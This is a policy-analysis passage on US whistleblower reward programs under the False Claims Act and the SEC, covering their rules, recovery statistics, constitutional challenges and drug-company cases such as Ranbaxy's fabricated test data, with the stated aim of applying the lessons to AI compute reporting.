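# Paying whistleblowers to expose false regulatory records: evidence from drug and securities enforcement, and its application to AI training and compute records

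## How does a program that pays whistleblowers work?

Under a whistleblower reward program, a government pays people who report wrongdoing, normally with a percentage of the money it then collects from the wrongdoer. These people, called whistleblowers, are usually employees or former employees of the wrongdoer. The United States has two main designs. Under the False Claims Act, which dates from the Civil War, a private person can sue a firm that has defrauded the government and keep a share of the proceeds. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the American financial markets, instead takes information from whistleblowers and pays them later if it leads to a successful case. Settlements and judgments under the False Claims Act came to more than $6.8 billion in fiscal 2025, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B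 in Fiscal Year 2025*. The SEC awarded whistleblowers over $158 million in fiscal 2026, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026).

### The regulator's problem

Regulators rely on records written by the firms they regulate. A drug company runs the trials of its own drug and submits the results. A factory keeps its own test logs, and an inspector reads them later. This works well enough when the firm is honest. When a firm falsifies a record, the people who know about it mostly work there, and they could lose their salaries and careers by reporting it.

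A false regulatory record is a document that a firm must keep for, or submit to, a regulator and that misstates a fact the regulator relies on. A log of a safety test that nobody ran is one. So is a developer's report of the training compute behind an AI model, if a law made the developer file it and the number is wrong. (Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations. A law can set a compute threshold, an amount above which legal duties apply, and then a developer just over the line has a reason to shade the figure.)

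A competently forged test log looks just like a real one, so it is harder to detect than an overcharge, which the customer may notice on the bill. Exposing forged records therefore depends heavily on insiders, meaning people whose work gives them direct knowledge of the records or of the facts they describe. The Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam* (2013) reports that a House committee said in 1986 that often an employee "may be the only person who can bring the information forward."

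A reward could make it more likely that someone detects a given falsehood, and it could deter firms from writing falsehoods because managers expect a colleague to report them. These two effects make statistics on the programs hard to interpret. A rising number of cases could mean better detection or more fraud, and a program that deterred all fraud would have no cases.

### A qui tam suit, from complaint to payment

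A hypothetical company makes infusion pumps. It must keep safety-test records for the Food and Drug Administration, and it sells the pumps to veterans' hospitals under contracts that require the same tests. A test engineer discovers that nobody ran the tests for a year and that someone typed in passing figures. The hospitals paid 50 invoices during that year, and the government lost $6.5 million.

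The engineer can file a qui tam suit, a lawsuit that a private person brings on the government's behalf in return for a share of any money recovered. The person who files is called the relator.

The Act protects public money, so the engineer needs more than a forged log to have a case. According to the Congressional Research Service, a firm is liable for a false record that is material to a claim for payment from the government, or to an obligation to pay the government. If no public money had gone into the pumps, she would have no case under the Act. A false record is material if it is capable of influencing the decision it was made to affect, which here is the hospitals' decision to pay. The engineer can probably show that, since the contracts required the tests. She must also show that the company acted knowingly, but reckless disregard of the truth is enough, and she doesn't have to prove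 a specific intent to defraud.

Under the qui tam section of the U.S. Code, a whistleblower files her complaint under seal, so the judge and the Justice Department can see it but the company cannot. She also gives the government a written account of substantially all the material evidence she has. The seal lasts at least 60 days, and the court can extend it if the government shows good cause. This lets officials investigate before the company knows that anyone has talked. Once she files, only the government may bring a related action on the same facts, so a second engineer who files a week later with the same evidence cannot bring a case.

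The government then decides whether to intervene, which means taking over the suit. If it does, government lawyers run the case, and the engineer remains a party with a limited say. The government can settle over her objection if the court finds the settlement fair, and it can have the case dismissed once she has had an opportunity for a hearing. If the government declines to intervene, she may pursue the suit alone, but the government can still step in later for good cause.

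If the suit succeeds, the company pays three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. The Congressional Research Service gives the penalty as $5,000 to $10,000 before adjustment for inflation. At the top of that range the sum is

3 × $6.5 million + 50 × $10,000 = $20 million.

(A company that reports itself within 30 days of learning of the fraud, cooperates fully and does so before any proceedings or known investigation may get away with double damages. That gives managers some reason to confess before an employee files.)

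If the government intervenes, the relator gets 15% to 25% of the proceeds, or $3 million to $5 million here, depending on how much she contributed to the case. If it declines, she gets 25% to 30%, or $5 million to $6 million, because she pursued the case in the government's place. One federal court described the 15% minimum as a finder's fee, due even to a relator who did nothing beyond filing the suit. If the government intervenes in a suit based mainly on public hearings, official reports or news stories, the court can award at most 10%. The court may also reduce the share of a relator who planned and started the fraud, and a relator convicted of a crime for her part in it gets nothing.

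### A tip to the SEC, from submission to payment

Now suppose the pump company's shares trade on a stock exchange and its annual report assured investors that every pump had passed its tests. That is a possible securities violation, so the engineer can send the SEC a tip (information about a possible violation submitted to an agency). The violation doesn't have to involve an invoice or a loss to the Treasury.

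To qualify for an award, a whistleblower must come forward early. Under the SEC rule *§ 240.21F-4 Other definitions*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), a submission is voluntary only if it arrives before the SEC, Congress or certain other authorities have asked her about the subject, and only if she had no existing legal duty to report the matter to the SEC. She must also provide original information, meaning facts or analysis that come from her and that the agency did not already have. An outsider can qualify by working out something from public documents that the public had missed. Going to the press first is risky. Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award* describes a man who was denied an award because he told a journalist about a possible foreign bribery scheme and brought the same information to the SEC only when its investigation was well under way.

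The same rule generally bars compliance staff, internal auditors and outside accountants, who are among the people best placed to spot a forged record, from claiming an award for what they learned in those jobs. Lawyers face separate limits on claiming awards for what clients tell them. For compliance staff and auditors, the bar lifts 120 days after they report the matter to their supervisor or to the firm's senior legal or compliance officers. It also lifts if they reasonably believe that the firm is obstructing an investigation, or that disclosure is necessary to prevent substantial financial injury to the firm or its investors. The exclusion doesn't apply to the engineer, because her job was to run tests. She may report inside the company first, and if she goes to the SEC within 120 days, the agency treats her tip as having arrived on the day of the internal report.

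A whistleblower can stay anonymous if a lawyer submits her tip to the SEC, but the U.S. Code requires her to give the SEC her name before it pays her.

The SEC takes over the case from here. She can earn an award only if her tip was specific and credible enough to make the staff open or widen an investigation, or if it contributed significantly to a case already in progress. The SEC must also win or settle an action with more than $1 million in sanctions, the fines and repayments imposed on the wrongdoer. It posts a notice of each such case, called a covered action, on its website, and whistleblowers must file a claim within 90 days to be paid.

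The award is 10% to 30% of what the SEC collects, shared among all the whistleblowers in the case. According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), officials set the percentage based on how much the information mattered and how much the whistleblower helped. They reduce the award if the whistleblower delayed unreasonably (eight awards that year) or took part in the misconduct (four awards). If the largest possible award is unlikely to exceed $5 million and nothing counts against the whistleblower, the SEC presumes that she gets the full 30%.

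If the SEC wins $20 million from the pump company and collects all of it, the engineer's award lies between $2 million and $6 million. Since $6 million is above the cutoff, the presumption does not help her. The result is slightly odd. With $16 million collected she could expect $4.8 million, while with $20 million collected a middling 20% would bring her only $4 million. (The SEC may not lower a percentage because the award looks too big, which softens the problem without removing it.)

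| How the invented case ends | Share | Payment to the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Qui tam suit, government intervenes, $20 million recovered | 15–25% | $3–5 million |
| Qui tam suit, government declines, she recovers $20 million | 25–30% | $5–6 million |
| Qui tam suit, government declines, she loses | none | $0 |
| SEC action, $20 million collected | 10–30% | $2–6 million |
| SEC action, $20 million ordered, nothing collected | 10–30% of nothing | $0 |
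| SEC takes no action | none | $0 |

A whistleblower can be granted an award and receive no money. In fiscal 2025, the SEC granted an award to a whistleblower who had explained complicated transactions to its staff and pointed them to witnesses, but it made no payment because it had not collected any money in the case.

### Control, cost and secrecy

The designs differ most when officials don't act. If the government declines a relator's suit, she can pursue it in court on her own. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor who accused her employer and others of Medicare fraud, did this for several years, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates*. A trial judge then dismissed her suit as unconstitutional, but an appeals court rejected that reasoning in September 2026. The SEC reward statute doesn't let a whistleblower bring her own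 suit if the staff never open her tip, or open it and drop it. She can appeal a refusal to pay an award, but not the size of an award within the legal range.

Continuing a suit after the government declines it is expensive. The relator has to find the evidence and the lawyers herself, and the government does not reimburse her. If she wins, the defendant pays her reasonable legal fees on top of her share. If she loses, she pays her own costs, and the court can make her pay the defendant's fees if it finds the suit clearly frivolous or meant to harass. The SEC pays for its own investigation and litigation, so its whistleblowers risk little beyond the cost of a lawyer. An engineer on a salary may well be better off with a smaller share of a case that someone else funds.

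A qui tam relator has more control over the case than an SEC whistleblower does, but less secrecy. When the seal on a qui tam complaint ends, the company normally learns who sued it, because the relator's name is usually in the title of the case. The SEC and its staff may not reveal anything that could reasonably identify a whistleblower until they have to disclose it to a defendant in a public proceeding, although they can share it in confidence with prosecutors and other regulators. Even so, if only three people had access to the test logs, for example, the company may be able to work out which of them reported it.

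Both laws also protect workers from retaliation. A worker who proves her employer retaliated can get her job back, along with double back pay and legal costs. The False Claims Act protects contractors as well as employees, and it covers efforts to stop a violation even if no suit follows. The SEC statute defines a whistleblower as someone who has given information to the SEC, so an engineer who has only told her boss may not be protected.

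### How Congress arrived at these terms

Congress wrote many of these rules to fix problems with earlier ones. The 1863 Act gave relators half of the recovery, and its sponsor, Senator Jacob Howard, defended it with the old idea of "setting a rogue to catch a rogue," or bribing one conspirator to betray the rest. By the 1940s, the Congressional Research Service recounts, relators were copying their complaints out of criminal indictments, and the Attorney General asked Congress to repeal the qui tam provisions. Congress kept them in 1943 but cut the relator's share to at most 25%, or 10% if the government ran the case, and barred suits that relied on information the government already had. It also gave the government 60 days to decide whether to take over a case. In 1986, after a year in which 45 of the 100 largest defense contractors had been under investigation for fraud, Congress raised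 the maximum share to 30% and damages from double to triple, and protected whistleblowers from retaliation. Until 2010 the SEC could pay rewards only in insider trading cases, up to 10% of the civil penalties, under the statute reproduced in Finch McCranie's *SEC “Bounties” for Whistleblowers*. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed that year after the financial crisis, extended rewards to securities violations generally and made payment mandatory for whistleblowers who qualify. The SEC (2011) adopted the new program's rules and forms the following year.

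## How much False Claims Act enforcement do whistleblower suits produce?

Whistleblower (qui tam) suits produced over $5.3 billion of the more than $6.8 billion in False Claims Act settlements and judgments that the Justice Department reported for the fiscal year ending September 30, 2025. Whistleblowers filed 1,297 new suits that year, while the government opened 401 investigations of its own. The overall dollar total and the number of new whistleblower suits were both the highest in the Act's history. But the total includes large judgments that the defendants haven't paid, and the government might have found some of the fraud without a whistleblower.

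### Fiscal 2025, with and without one verdict

The Department of Justice's *Fraud Statistics*, a set of tables that starts in October 1986, lists the year's total as $6.89 billion. Qui tam suits accounted for $5.34 billion of it, or 77.5%, with $3.05 billion from suits the government had joined and $2.29 billion from suits it had declined.

The figure for declined suits is more than seven times the previous year's, and one case accounts for most of it. Janssen, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, lost a jury trial over its drug marketing, and the judgment came to $1.64 billion. Janssen has appealed, and the government has not received any of the money, as TAF Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025* points out. (TAF Coalition champions whistleblower suits, so it had no obvious motive to talk the record down.) Without Janssen, the qui tam share is

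($5.34 billion − $1.64 billion) ÷ ($6.89 billion − $1.64 billion) = 70.5%.

Excluding Janssen also lowers the year's total to $5.25 billion, which is not a record because the 2014 and 2021 totals were higher. TAF Coalition also names a $290 million judgment against CVS Caremark that is on appeal, and excluding both lowers the qui tam share to about 69%.

In August 2025 the department told the appeals court that the trial judge in the Janssen case had made multiple errors and that the case needed a fresh look, according to Law360's *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC, et al*, a page that tracks related litigation. Less than five months later, the department announced a record total that included the Janssen verdict.

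Relators' awards came to $330 million, or 6.2% of the qui tam total, although the law normally entitles a successful relator to at least 15%. Morgan Lewis' *DOJ Announces Highest Ever Annual False Claims Act Recoveries* (2026) calls the award figures remarkably low, and in the past 15 years only 2021 had lower total awards. They were low mostly because the government pays relators out of money it has collected, and it has collected nothing from Janssen.

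The awards therefore give a rough check on how much money came in. If relators got 15% to 25% in the suits that the government joined and 25% to 30% in the others, the 2025 awards correspond to between $1.3 billion and $2.1 billion of collected money. The same calculation for 2024 gives $1.9 billion to $3.0 billion, and the qui tam total reported for that year, $2.6 billion, falls inside the range. The total for 2025 is far outside it, even without Janssen and CVS Caremark. (Other unpaid judgments may explain part of the gap. TAF Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* lists one of $948.8 million against Omnicare from the same year.)

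Over $5.7 billion of the year's total, or 83%, related to health care, where the department focused on managed care, prescription drugs and unnecessary treatment. It also pursued military contractors, importers who lied about goods to avoid customs duties, and contractors who broke cybersecurity requirements. The cybersecurity cases are closest to an AI regulator's concerns, because outsiders cannot easily check a contractor's statements about its own security.

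### The record since 1986

| Fiscal year | New qui tam suits | Other new matters | Total, $ billion | From qui tam suits, $ billion | Qui tam share | Awards to relators, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 31 | 340 | 0.09 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1995 | 269 | 232 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 47% | 0.05 |
| 2005 | 407 | 107 | 1.43 | 1.16 | 81% | 0.17 |
| 2014 | 716 | 119 | 6.16 | 4.48 | 73% | 0.72 |
| 2021 | 598 | 212 | 5.71 | 1.69 | 30% | 0.26 |
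| 2022 | 660 | 305 | 2.26 | 2.01 | 89% | 0.50 |
| 2024 | 980 | 425 | 3.13 | 2.63 | 84% | 0.48 |
| 2025 | 1,297 | 401 | 6.89 | 5.34 | 78% | 0.33 |
| All years | 18,253 | 7,573 | 85.65 | 60.97 | 71% | 9.96 |

In the first year after Congress raised the rewards in 1986, whistleblowers filed 31 qui tam suits and recovered nothing. New qui tam suits first outnumbered the government's own new matters in 1995, and they have brought in more than half the money recovered in every year since 1997 except 2006 and 2021. These figures come from the Department of Justice.

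The share for any single year is unreliable. It rose from 30% in 2021 to 89% in 2022, mainly because the amount from the government's own cases fell from $4 billion to $250 million. The 71% share for the whole period is more stable but probably a little too high, because until October 2019 the department's figures for non-whistleblower cases left out those that the United States Attorneys, the local federal prosecutors, had handled separately.

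The number of new suits has almost doubled since 2022, from 660 to 1,297. Health care suits rose from 372 to 458, and defense suits stayed at 41. Most of the growth was in suits about other kinds of public money, which rose from 247 to 798. TAF Coalition says the Justice Department seems to attribute the growth to "data miners," who use AI to look for signs of fraud in public data. The department has recently invited more suits of this kind.

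The growth in suits since 2022 is weak evidence that more insiders are coming forward, because data miners can find some false claims using public data. For example, they can notice that a company with three employees received a loan meant for a company with fifty. But nobody can discover from such data that a test engineer entered passing figures for a test that never took place, unless the company published something that reveals it.

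### What the qui tam share leaves out

The share shows who brought the successful cases. It would also show how much fraud whistleblowers uncover if the government would never have found any of those cases itself, which is unlikely. Suppose the engineer at the pump company files her suit a month before an inspector would have noticed that the test equipment had been broken all year. The department will record the $20 million as a qui tam recovery, even though her suit exposed the fraud only a month sooner. To distinguish her case from one that would have stayed hidden, researchers need to compare similar firms or periods with and without rewards, which they can't do with a table of recoveries.

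The qui tam total can also include money that has little to do with the relator's claims. Government lawyers who join a suit about one false record may find other violations and settle everything together. According to the notes to its tables, the department calculates the relator's award only on the part of a settlement that comes from her claims, which may be less than the whole.

Declined suits provide a rough lower bound on what relators add. In these cases the government has seen the evidence and chosen not to take the case on, so without the relator there would probably have been no recovery. Declined suits have produced $7.9 billion since 1986, or about $5.9 billion without Janssen and CVS Caremark. That is around 7% of all False Claims Act money with the same two judgments left out. The true contribution is presumably much larger, because it also includes every intervened case that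 the government would not have found. (Even the lower bound is not completely secure. As one court has noted, the government may leave a case to a relator because it respects her lawyers.)

None of these figures measures fraud that nobody reported. TAF Coalition calculates that the 2025 qui tam total equals 0.076% of federal spending of $7.011 trillion. It believes that billions of dollars of fraud go undiscovered every year. That is plausible, but the ratio can't show it, because a low ratio could equally mean that there isn't much fraud to find.

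The most serious gap for the problem of false regulatory records is that the department sorts cases by the agency that lost money rather than by the kind of lie. A hospital that billed for imaginary patients and a drug company that invented trial data would both appear under the Department of Health and Human Services. The $61 billion shows that people will report fraud for a share of the proceeds, but not how often they report forged test logs.

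### Suits the government declines

The government declines to join most qui tam suits, which then go forward without it or not at all. HSF Kramer's *Digging Into FCA Stats Part 2* (2021) found that, over a decade of cases, defendants paid in 90% of the suits the government joined and 10% of those it declined.

These rates imply that most suits fail. If the government joined 20 of every 100 suits, for example, 18 of those would bring in money, along with 8 of the 80 it declined. The other 74 would bring in nothing. (The department's tables don't give the number of suits it joins, so the 20 is only an illustration.)

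Declined suits usually recover small sums even when they succeed. Of those that recovered anything, 60% brought in $1 million or less, according to HSF Kramer's *Digging Into FCA Stats Part 3* (2021). The firm put declined suits' share of qui tam recoveries over the decade at 7%, and the department's latest tables put it at nearly 9% for 2011 to 2020. Declined suits nevertheless took up most of the effort that defendants and courts spent on litigation.

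The typical relator gets nothing, but a few very large awards raise the average. Relators have received $9.96 billion from 18,253 suits, or about $546,000 per suit filed. The eventual average will be somewhat higher because some of those suits are still pending.

Critics, including two lawyers in a 2021 Law360 guest article, argue that most declined suits are meritless and that the government should end more of them. The article proposed that the Justice Department consider dismissing every suit it declines. DeMar and Brooker (2021), in *FCA Relator Pursuit Of DOJ's Declined Cases Is Vital*, called this account "both false and dangerous."

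The success rates fit two explanations, so they don't settle the argument. The department may be good at picking strong cases, or its participation may make cases more likely to succeed, since it has more resources than a relator and can threaten to bar a company from future government business. Losing that business could ruin a defense contractor or a hospital chain, so such a company may be more willing to settle a weak case that the government has joined than a strong one that it hasn't.

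The best evidence on how the Justice Department chooses which qui tam suits to join comes from Engstrom (2013), *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement*, which analyzes about 4,000 suits filed between 1986 and 2011. Engstrom found that the department has a substantial ability to tell strong cases from weak ones, and found at best tentative evidence that party politics affects its choices. But the department also responded to factors other than merit, including its own shortage of resources and the defendant's corporate power. Engstrom therefore warned courts against treating the department's decision not to join a suit as a sign that the case is weak.

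He also found that the department was substantially more likely to join suits brought by experienced qui tam lawyers. This is odd for an understaffed agency, since those lawyers are the most able to proceed alone. Engstrom suggests that the reward scale explains it. On the engineer's $20 million recovery, the minimum award is $3 million if the government joins and $5 million if it declines, so leaving a good case to her will usually cost the government more. Congress set the higher percentage to encourage relators to continue when officials won't act, but it also gives officials a reason to take over cases where their help is least needed.

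An insider with strong evidence but an inexperienced lawyer could easily end up without the government as a partner or the means to continue alone. This is a bigger problem for someone reporting a technical falsehood than for someone reporting an overcharge, because proving what the record should have said would require expensive experts.

### Are qui tam suits constitutional?

The constitutionality of qui tam suits, in which private people sue in the government's name, is in dispute. The companies that Clarissa Zafirov accused of Medicare fraud argued that these suits violate three clauses of Article II of the Constitution: the Vesting Clause, which gives the executive power to the President; the Take Care Clause, which requires the President to see that the laws are faithfully executed; and the Appointments Clause, which sets out how the government must appoint its officers.

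In 2024 Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle, of a federal trial court in Florida, agreed with them about appointments. Under the Supreme Court's test, a person is an officer of the United States if she exercises significant authority under federal law and occupies a continuing position that the law established. Mizelle held that a relator does both. She reasoned that a relator's power to enforce the law resembles that of special prosecutors and members of the Federal Election Commission, who are officers, and that an "office of relator" exists whether or not anyone fills it. She dismissed the case because nobody had appointed Zafirov, who therefore had no authority to sue. A single judge in that district has ruled this way twice, according to Holland & Knight (2026), while most trial courts have rejected the argument.

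The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed the decision on September 1, 2026. The opinion, reproduced in Law.co's *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (2026), rests entirely on the conclusion that a relator's position is not continuing. The judges reasoned that a relator's role ends with her case and that she gets no salary, only one payment if she wins. Her duties are also personal, because no other relator can take her place if she abandons the suit. The judges compared her to a surgeon whom the government paid for each pension applicant he examined. The Supreme Court held in the nineteenth century that the surgeon was not an officer.

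The hardest precedent for this view was *Morrison v. Olson*, a 1988 case about independent counsels, the lawyers whom courts once appointed to investigate senior officials. The Supreme Court treated an independent counsel as an officer even though her job, like a relator's, was temporary and limited to a single task. The Eleventh Circuit distinguished the case because an independent counsel was on the public payroll and a successor could take over her work partway through, whereas a relator has no salary or successor. That distinction is real, but it barely addresses the critics' main objection, that a private person wields the government's power to sue.

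The court didn't decide whether relators exercise significant authority, and it sent the arguments under the other two clauses back to Mizelle. Arnold & Porter's *A Continuing Question* (2026) describes those arguments as claims that relators are not accountable to the President and that only the President may bring enforcement suits for the United States. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) notes that Mizelle has already written that relators exercise "core executive power," so she may well be receptive.

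Much of the remaining dispute is about who controls the suits. The government can later join a suit it first declined and have it dismissed, and the Supreme Court held in 2023 that judges should allow this in "all but the most exceptional cases." But Engstrom found that the Justice Department rarely ends suits. Li (2025), in *Revisiting the False Claims Act*, argues that this gap between legal power and practice leaves the Act vulnerable. Li wants Congress to push the department to dismiss more weak suits and to give it broad authority to object to settlements between relators and defendants.

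The government recently used its power to dismiss qui tam suits against Brook Jackson, a relator who had worked for about two weeks at a contractor that ran test sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. She alleged that Pfizer had submitted fabricated or manipulated data to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The government declined to take over her suit and later sought its dismissal, arguing that the claims lacked merit, conflicted with public health policy and would burden the agencies with demands for documents. The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal on November 13, 2026, in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*. The ruling helps defenders of qui tam suits because it confirms that officials can stop a relator. It is less encouraging for insiders because the FDA, which relied on the disputed records, was also one of the agencies the suit would have burdened.

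Every appeals court that has ruled on whether qui tam suits are constitutional has upheld them, but the Supreme Court may take up the question. In the 2023 case, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote in dissent that there are "substantial arguments that the qui tam device is inconsistent with Article ..." Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, wrote that the Court should consider the issue in an appropriate case, but did not say that the suits are unconstitutional. The Court needs four votes to hear a case, so these three justices would need one more.

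If the Court struck down qui tam suits, the government could still bring its own cases under the Act, but it would lose the suits that produced 71% of the money. The SEC's program would not face the same objection, because the agency's staff bring every case and the whistleblower only supplies information. A legislature that wanted to reward insiders at AI companies could avoid the dispute by copying the SEC's program.

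Lower courts are still hearing constitutional challenges. The Sixth Circuit refused to revisit the question in January 2026, while two Fifth Circuit judges have criticized qui tam suits in separate opinions. Janssen raised the constitutional objections in its appeal, which the Third Circuit heard in March 2026. The court then appointed a mediator, and the case was still pending in October, according to Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026). A settlement would end the case without a constitutional ruling, and it would probably bring in much less than the $1.64 billion the department has already counted.

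## Have drug company whistleblowers exposed falsified records?

Drug company whistleblowers have exposed falsified records, but not often. Most of the large suits they won concerned marketing, kickbacks or prices. The main exception is Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs that pleaded guilty in 2013 to lying to the FDA and paid $500 million. A former Ranbaxy engineer had told the agency about fabricated data almost eight years before the plea. Insiders who alleged false data in trials of a mumps vaccine and a COVID-19 vaccine recovered nothing on those claims. Such claims are difficult partly because the False Claims Act covers lies that cost the government money, which lies to a regulator may not do.

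### What the drug companies did wrong

Almashat, Lang and colleagues (2018), in *Twenty-Seven Years of Pharmaceutical Industry Criminal and Civil Penalties*, counted 412 settlements and judgments against drug makers from 1991 to 2017, worth $38.6 billion. They did the count for Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants larger penalties. Whistleblowers were at least partly responsible for 92 of the 170 federal settlements but only 17 of the 242 state ones.

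The count also breaks settlements down by type of violation, and one settlement can involve several. The right-hand column below covers the 15 whistleblower cases among the 20 largest settlements.

| Violation | All 412 settlements | 15 largest whistleblower settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Overcharging government health programs | 204 | 6 |
| Unlawful promotion | 117 | 10 |
| Kickbacks | 63 | 10 |
| Concealing data | 16 | 4 |
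| Poor manufacturing | 12 | 2 |
| Other (such as monopoly practices and pollution) | 54 | 1 |

Falsified data belongs under "concealing data," which accounts for 16 of the 466 violations, or 3.4%. The true share involving falsified data is probably lower, because Almashat and colleagues put companies that hid unfavorable studies in the same category. It could be higher if prosecutors settled some forgery cases under another heading, such as poor manufacturing.

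Four of the 15 large whistleblower settlements involved concealed data. Three of those, with GlaxoSmithKline, Abbott and Johnson & Johnson, also involved unlawful promotion. GlaxoSmithKline had failed to report safety data about a diabetes drug, which is an omission rather than a forgery. The fourth settlement, with Ranbaxy, was for $500 million, or 3% of the $16.9 billion total for the 15.

These figures separate price fraud from falsified records, although the two overlap. Drug makers must report their lowest prices to Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, and pay it rebates based on those reports, so a false price report is also a false record in a government file. Troy Sheldon, a former employee of Forest Laboratories, alleges that the company left some discounts out of its reports and so underpaid rebates by an estimated $686 million. An appeals court recently revived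 his suit, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Third Circuit Hears Oral Arguments in $1.6 Billion Johnson & Johnson Appeal*.

Price reports are the easiest false records to punish under the Act because the false number is used directly to calculate what the company owes. Outsiders can also check them more easily than test data, since pharmacies and wholesalers know what they paid. That may be why the states, which brought the vast majority of overcharging cases, rarely needed a whistleblower.

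The people who brought the marketing suits mostly worked in sales. Kesselheim, Mello and Studdert (2011), in *Strategies and Practices in Off-Label Marketing of Pharmaceuticals*, read 41 whistleblower complaints from 18 cases that the Justice Department had joined. All of them alleged off-label marketing, which means promoting a drug for uses that the FDA has not approved. Doctors may prescribe drugs for these uses, but companies may not promote them. Of the 55 whistleblowers, 39 were sales representatives, 11 were sales or accounting managers, and five were doctors from outside the company. A sample of marketing cases would be expected to include many salespeople, but most of the big whistleblower settlements also came from marketing cases. A company may give thousands of representatives the same illegal sales pitch, while only a few people in a laboratory might know about a forged test.

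Some of these complaints did describe false or doctored documents. Twelve described direct orders to hide the marketing, for example by removing every mention of it from internal reports. Eleven described false billing codes, and a few said that companies had misreported how patients fared in company-sponsored studies. But these documents mostly misled insurers, doctors or anyone who might later investigate the company, rather than the officials who approve drugs.

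### Janssen and the marketing of two HIV drugs

Two whistleblowers won a $1.64 billion judgment against Janssen, the largest ever under the False Claims Act, in a case that did not involve forged records. Jessica Penelow and Christine Brancaccio sued in 2012 over the promotion of two HIV drugs, Prezista and Intelence, and the government left them to pursue the suit themselves. They argued that Janssen's sales force persuaded doctors to prescribe the drugs for unapproved uses, and that government health programs then paid for prescriptions they should not have covered.

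After a six-week trial in 2024, the jury found 159,574 false claims and $120 million in damages, according to the trial judge's opinion, Quraishi (2025), in *United States ex rel. Penelow v. Janssen Products, LP*. Bloomberg Government's *J&J Unit to Fight Historic $1.6 Billion False Claims Act Award* (2026) puts the penalties at $1.28 billion, or about $8,000 per claim, on top of the tripled damages:

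3 × $120 million + 159,574 × $8,000 = $1.64 billion.

More than three-quarters of the judgment therefore comes from the number of claims rather than the government's loss. This favors suits about products the government buys often and in small amounts. A forged test that led to a single large purchase could cost the government just as much but bring a far smaller penalty.

The relators used statistics and did not have to show what happened in any particular doctor's office. Their expert found that doctors who had heard the off-label pitch prescribed the drugs off-label at much higher rates than doctors Janssen had not contacted. Quraishi held that this and other circumstantial evidence was enough for a jury.

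Janssen also argued that its marketing could not have mattered to the government, because Medicare had known about the accusations for more than a decade and still paid for the drugs. In response, the relators cited testimony from Janssen's president that the government would demand its money back if it discovered such marketing. The jury believed the relators. At the appeal hearing in March 2026, before the case went to mediation, the judges expressed uncertainty about the evidence and the jury instructions, according to Law360's *Jessica Penelow, et al v. Janssen Products LP* (2026).

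### Ranbaxy's fabricated data

Inspectors from the World Health Organization (WHO) examined tests of Ranbaxy's AIDS drugs at an outside laboratory, Vimta, and found identical results for different patients. A colleague told Rajinder Kumar, a manager at Ranbaxy, that the problem went much further. In August 2004 Kumar asked Dinesh Thakur, an American-trained engineer who worked under him managing research information, to go through the company's products, market by market, and find out what was true. *Dirty medicine* (Eban, 2013), a Fortune investigation that draws on more than 1,000 confidential company documents, gives the fullest account.

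Thakur's project managers compared Ranbaxy's manufacturing data with what the company had told regulators. After ten days, they had enough for a preliminary report. Of the 163 products that Ranbaxy had won approval for and sold in Brazil since 2000, it had fully and accurately tested only eight. Elsewhere it had submitted invented data or data from different products. Employees described a colleague's trick of leaving a backdated document in a steam room overnight to make it look old.

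The American applications had problems too. The FDA required tests on fairly large batches, to show that Ranbaxy could manufacture at scale. Former employees told Eban that the company sometimes tested small laboratory batches and reported them as large ones. In some tests meant to show that its copy worked like the brand-name drug, Ranbaxy used the brand-name drug in place of the copy.

Late in 2004 Kumar told a committee of the board that the company had fabricated data for more than 200 products in more than 40 countries. He proposed withdrawing the affected drugs and informing regulators. The directors gave him no support, and he resigned within two days. Company auditors then spent ten weeks in Thakur's department, and the company accused him of browsing pornography at work. Thakur says the company's computer staff planted the evidence. He resigned in April 2005.

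In August 2005 he wrote to regulators in the United States, Britain and Brazil and to the WHO, using a false name and posing as a company scientist who wrote poor English. Nobody replied. He then wrote to the head of the FDA, and an FDA official persuaded him to join a conference call. By October the agency had found him credible and asked for urgent inspections. In its memo, the agency advised inspectors to collect documents on the day they requested them, because he had said that the company forged documents overnight.

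FDA inspectors had visited Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib plant in December 2004 and found nothing wrong. They went back in February 2006 with Thakur's information. The company had almost three months' notice, and Thakur warned the FDA that senior managers were staying at the plant to produce the missing paperwork. The inspectors still found that staff routinely threw away raw data and that a written company procedure allowed it. The chambers for testing how drugs age were full of samples with no logbooks to identify them. The inspectors also took samples of an acne drug, which degraded long before its expiration date.

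These two visits are the best evidence in the drug cases that an insider can help a regulator detect false records. The same agency went to the same plant 14 months apart, and the biggest known difference was the tip. But in early 2005 Ranbaxy was also moving production of its American drugs to Paonta Sahib from an older plant, so the inspectors may have had more to find the second time.

Outsiders also caught some of the forgeries on their own. The WHO's inspectors noticed the Vimta results because whoever invented them had copied them from patient to patient. Kathy Spreen, an executive in Ranbaxy's American office, became suspicious when blood-test curves for its drugs matched those of the brand-name drugs almost perfectly. She spent months asking for the underlying data and never got it. Outsiders could spot careless forgery, but it took people with access to the company's files to establish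 how many products it affected.

The punishment came slowly:

| Date | Event | Time since Thakur's first message |
|---|---|---|
| August 2005 | Thakur writes to regulators | – |
| February 2006 | FDA inspects Paonta Sahib with his information | 6 months |
| June 2006 | FDA stops considering new drugs from the plant | 10 months |
| February 2007 | Investigators search the American headquarters | 1½ years |
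| 2007 | Thakur files a qui tam suit | about 2 years |
| 2008 | FDA blocks imports of 30 drugs from two plants | about 3 years |
| January 2012 | Ranbaxy comes under a court-enforced agreement | 6 years, 5 months |
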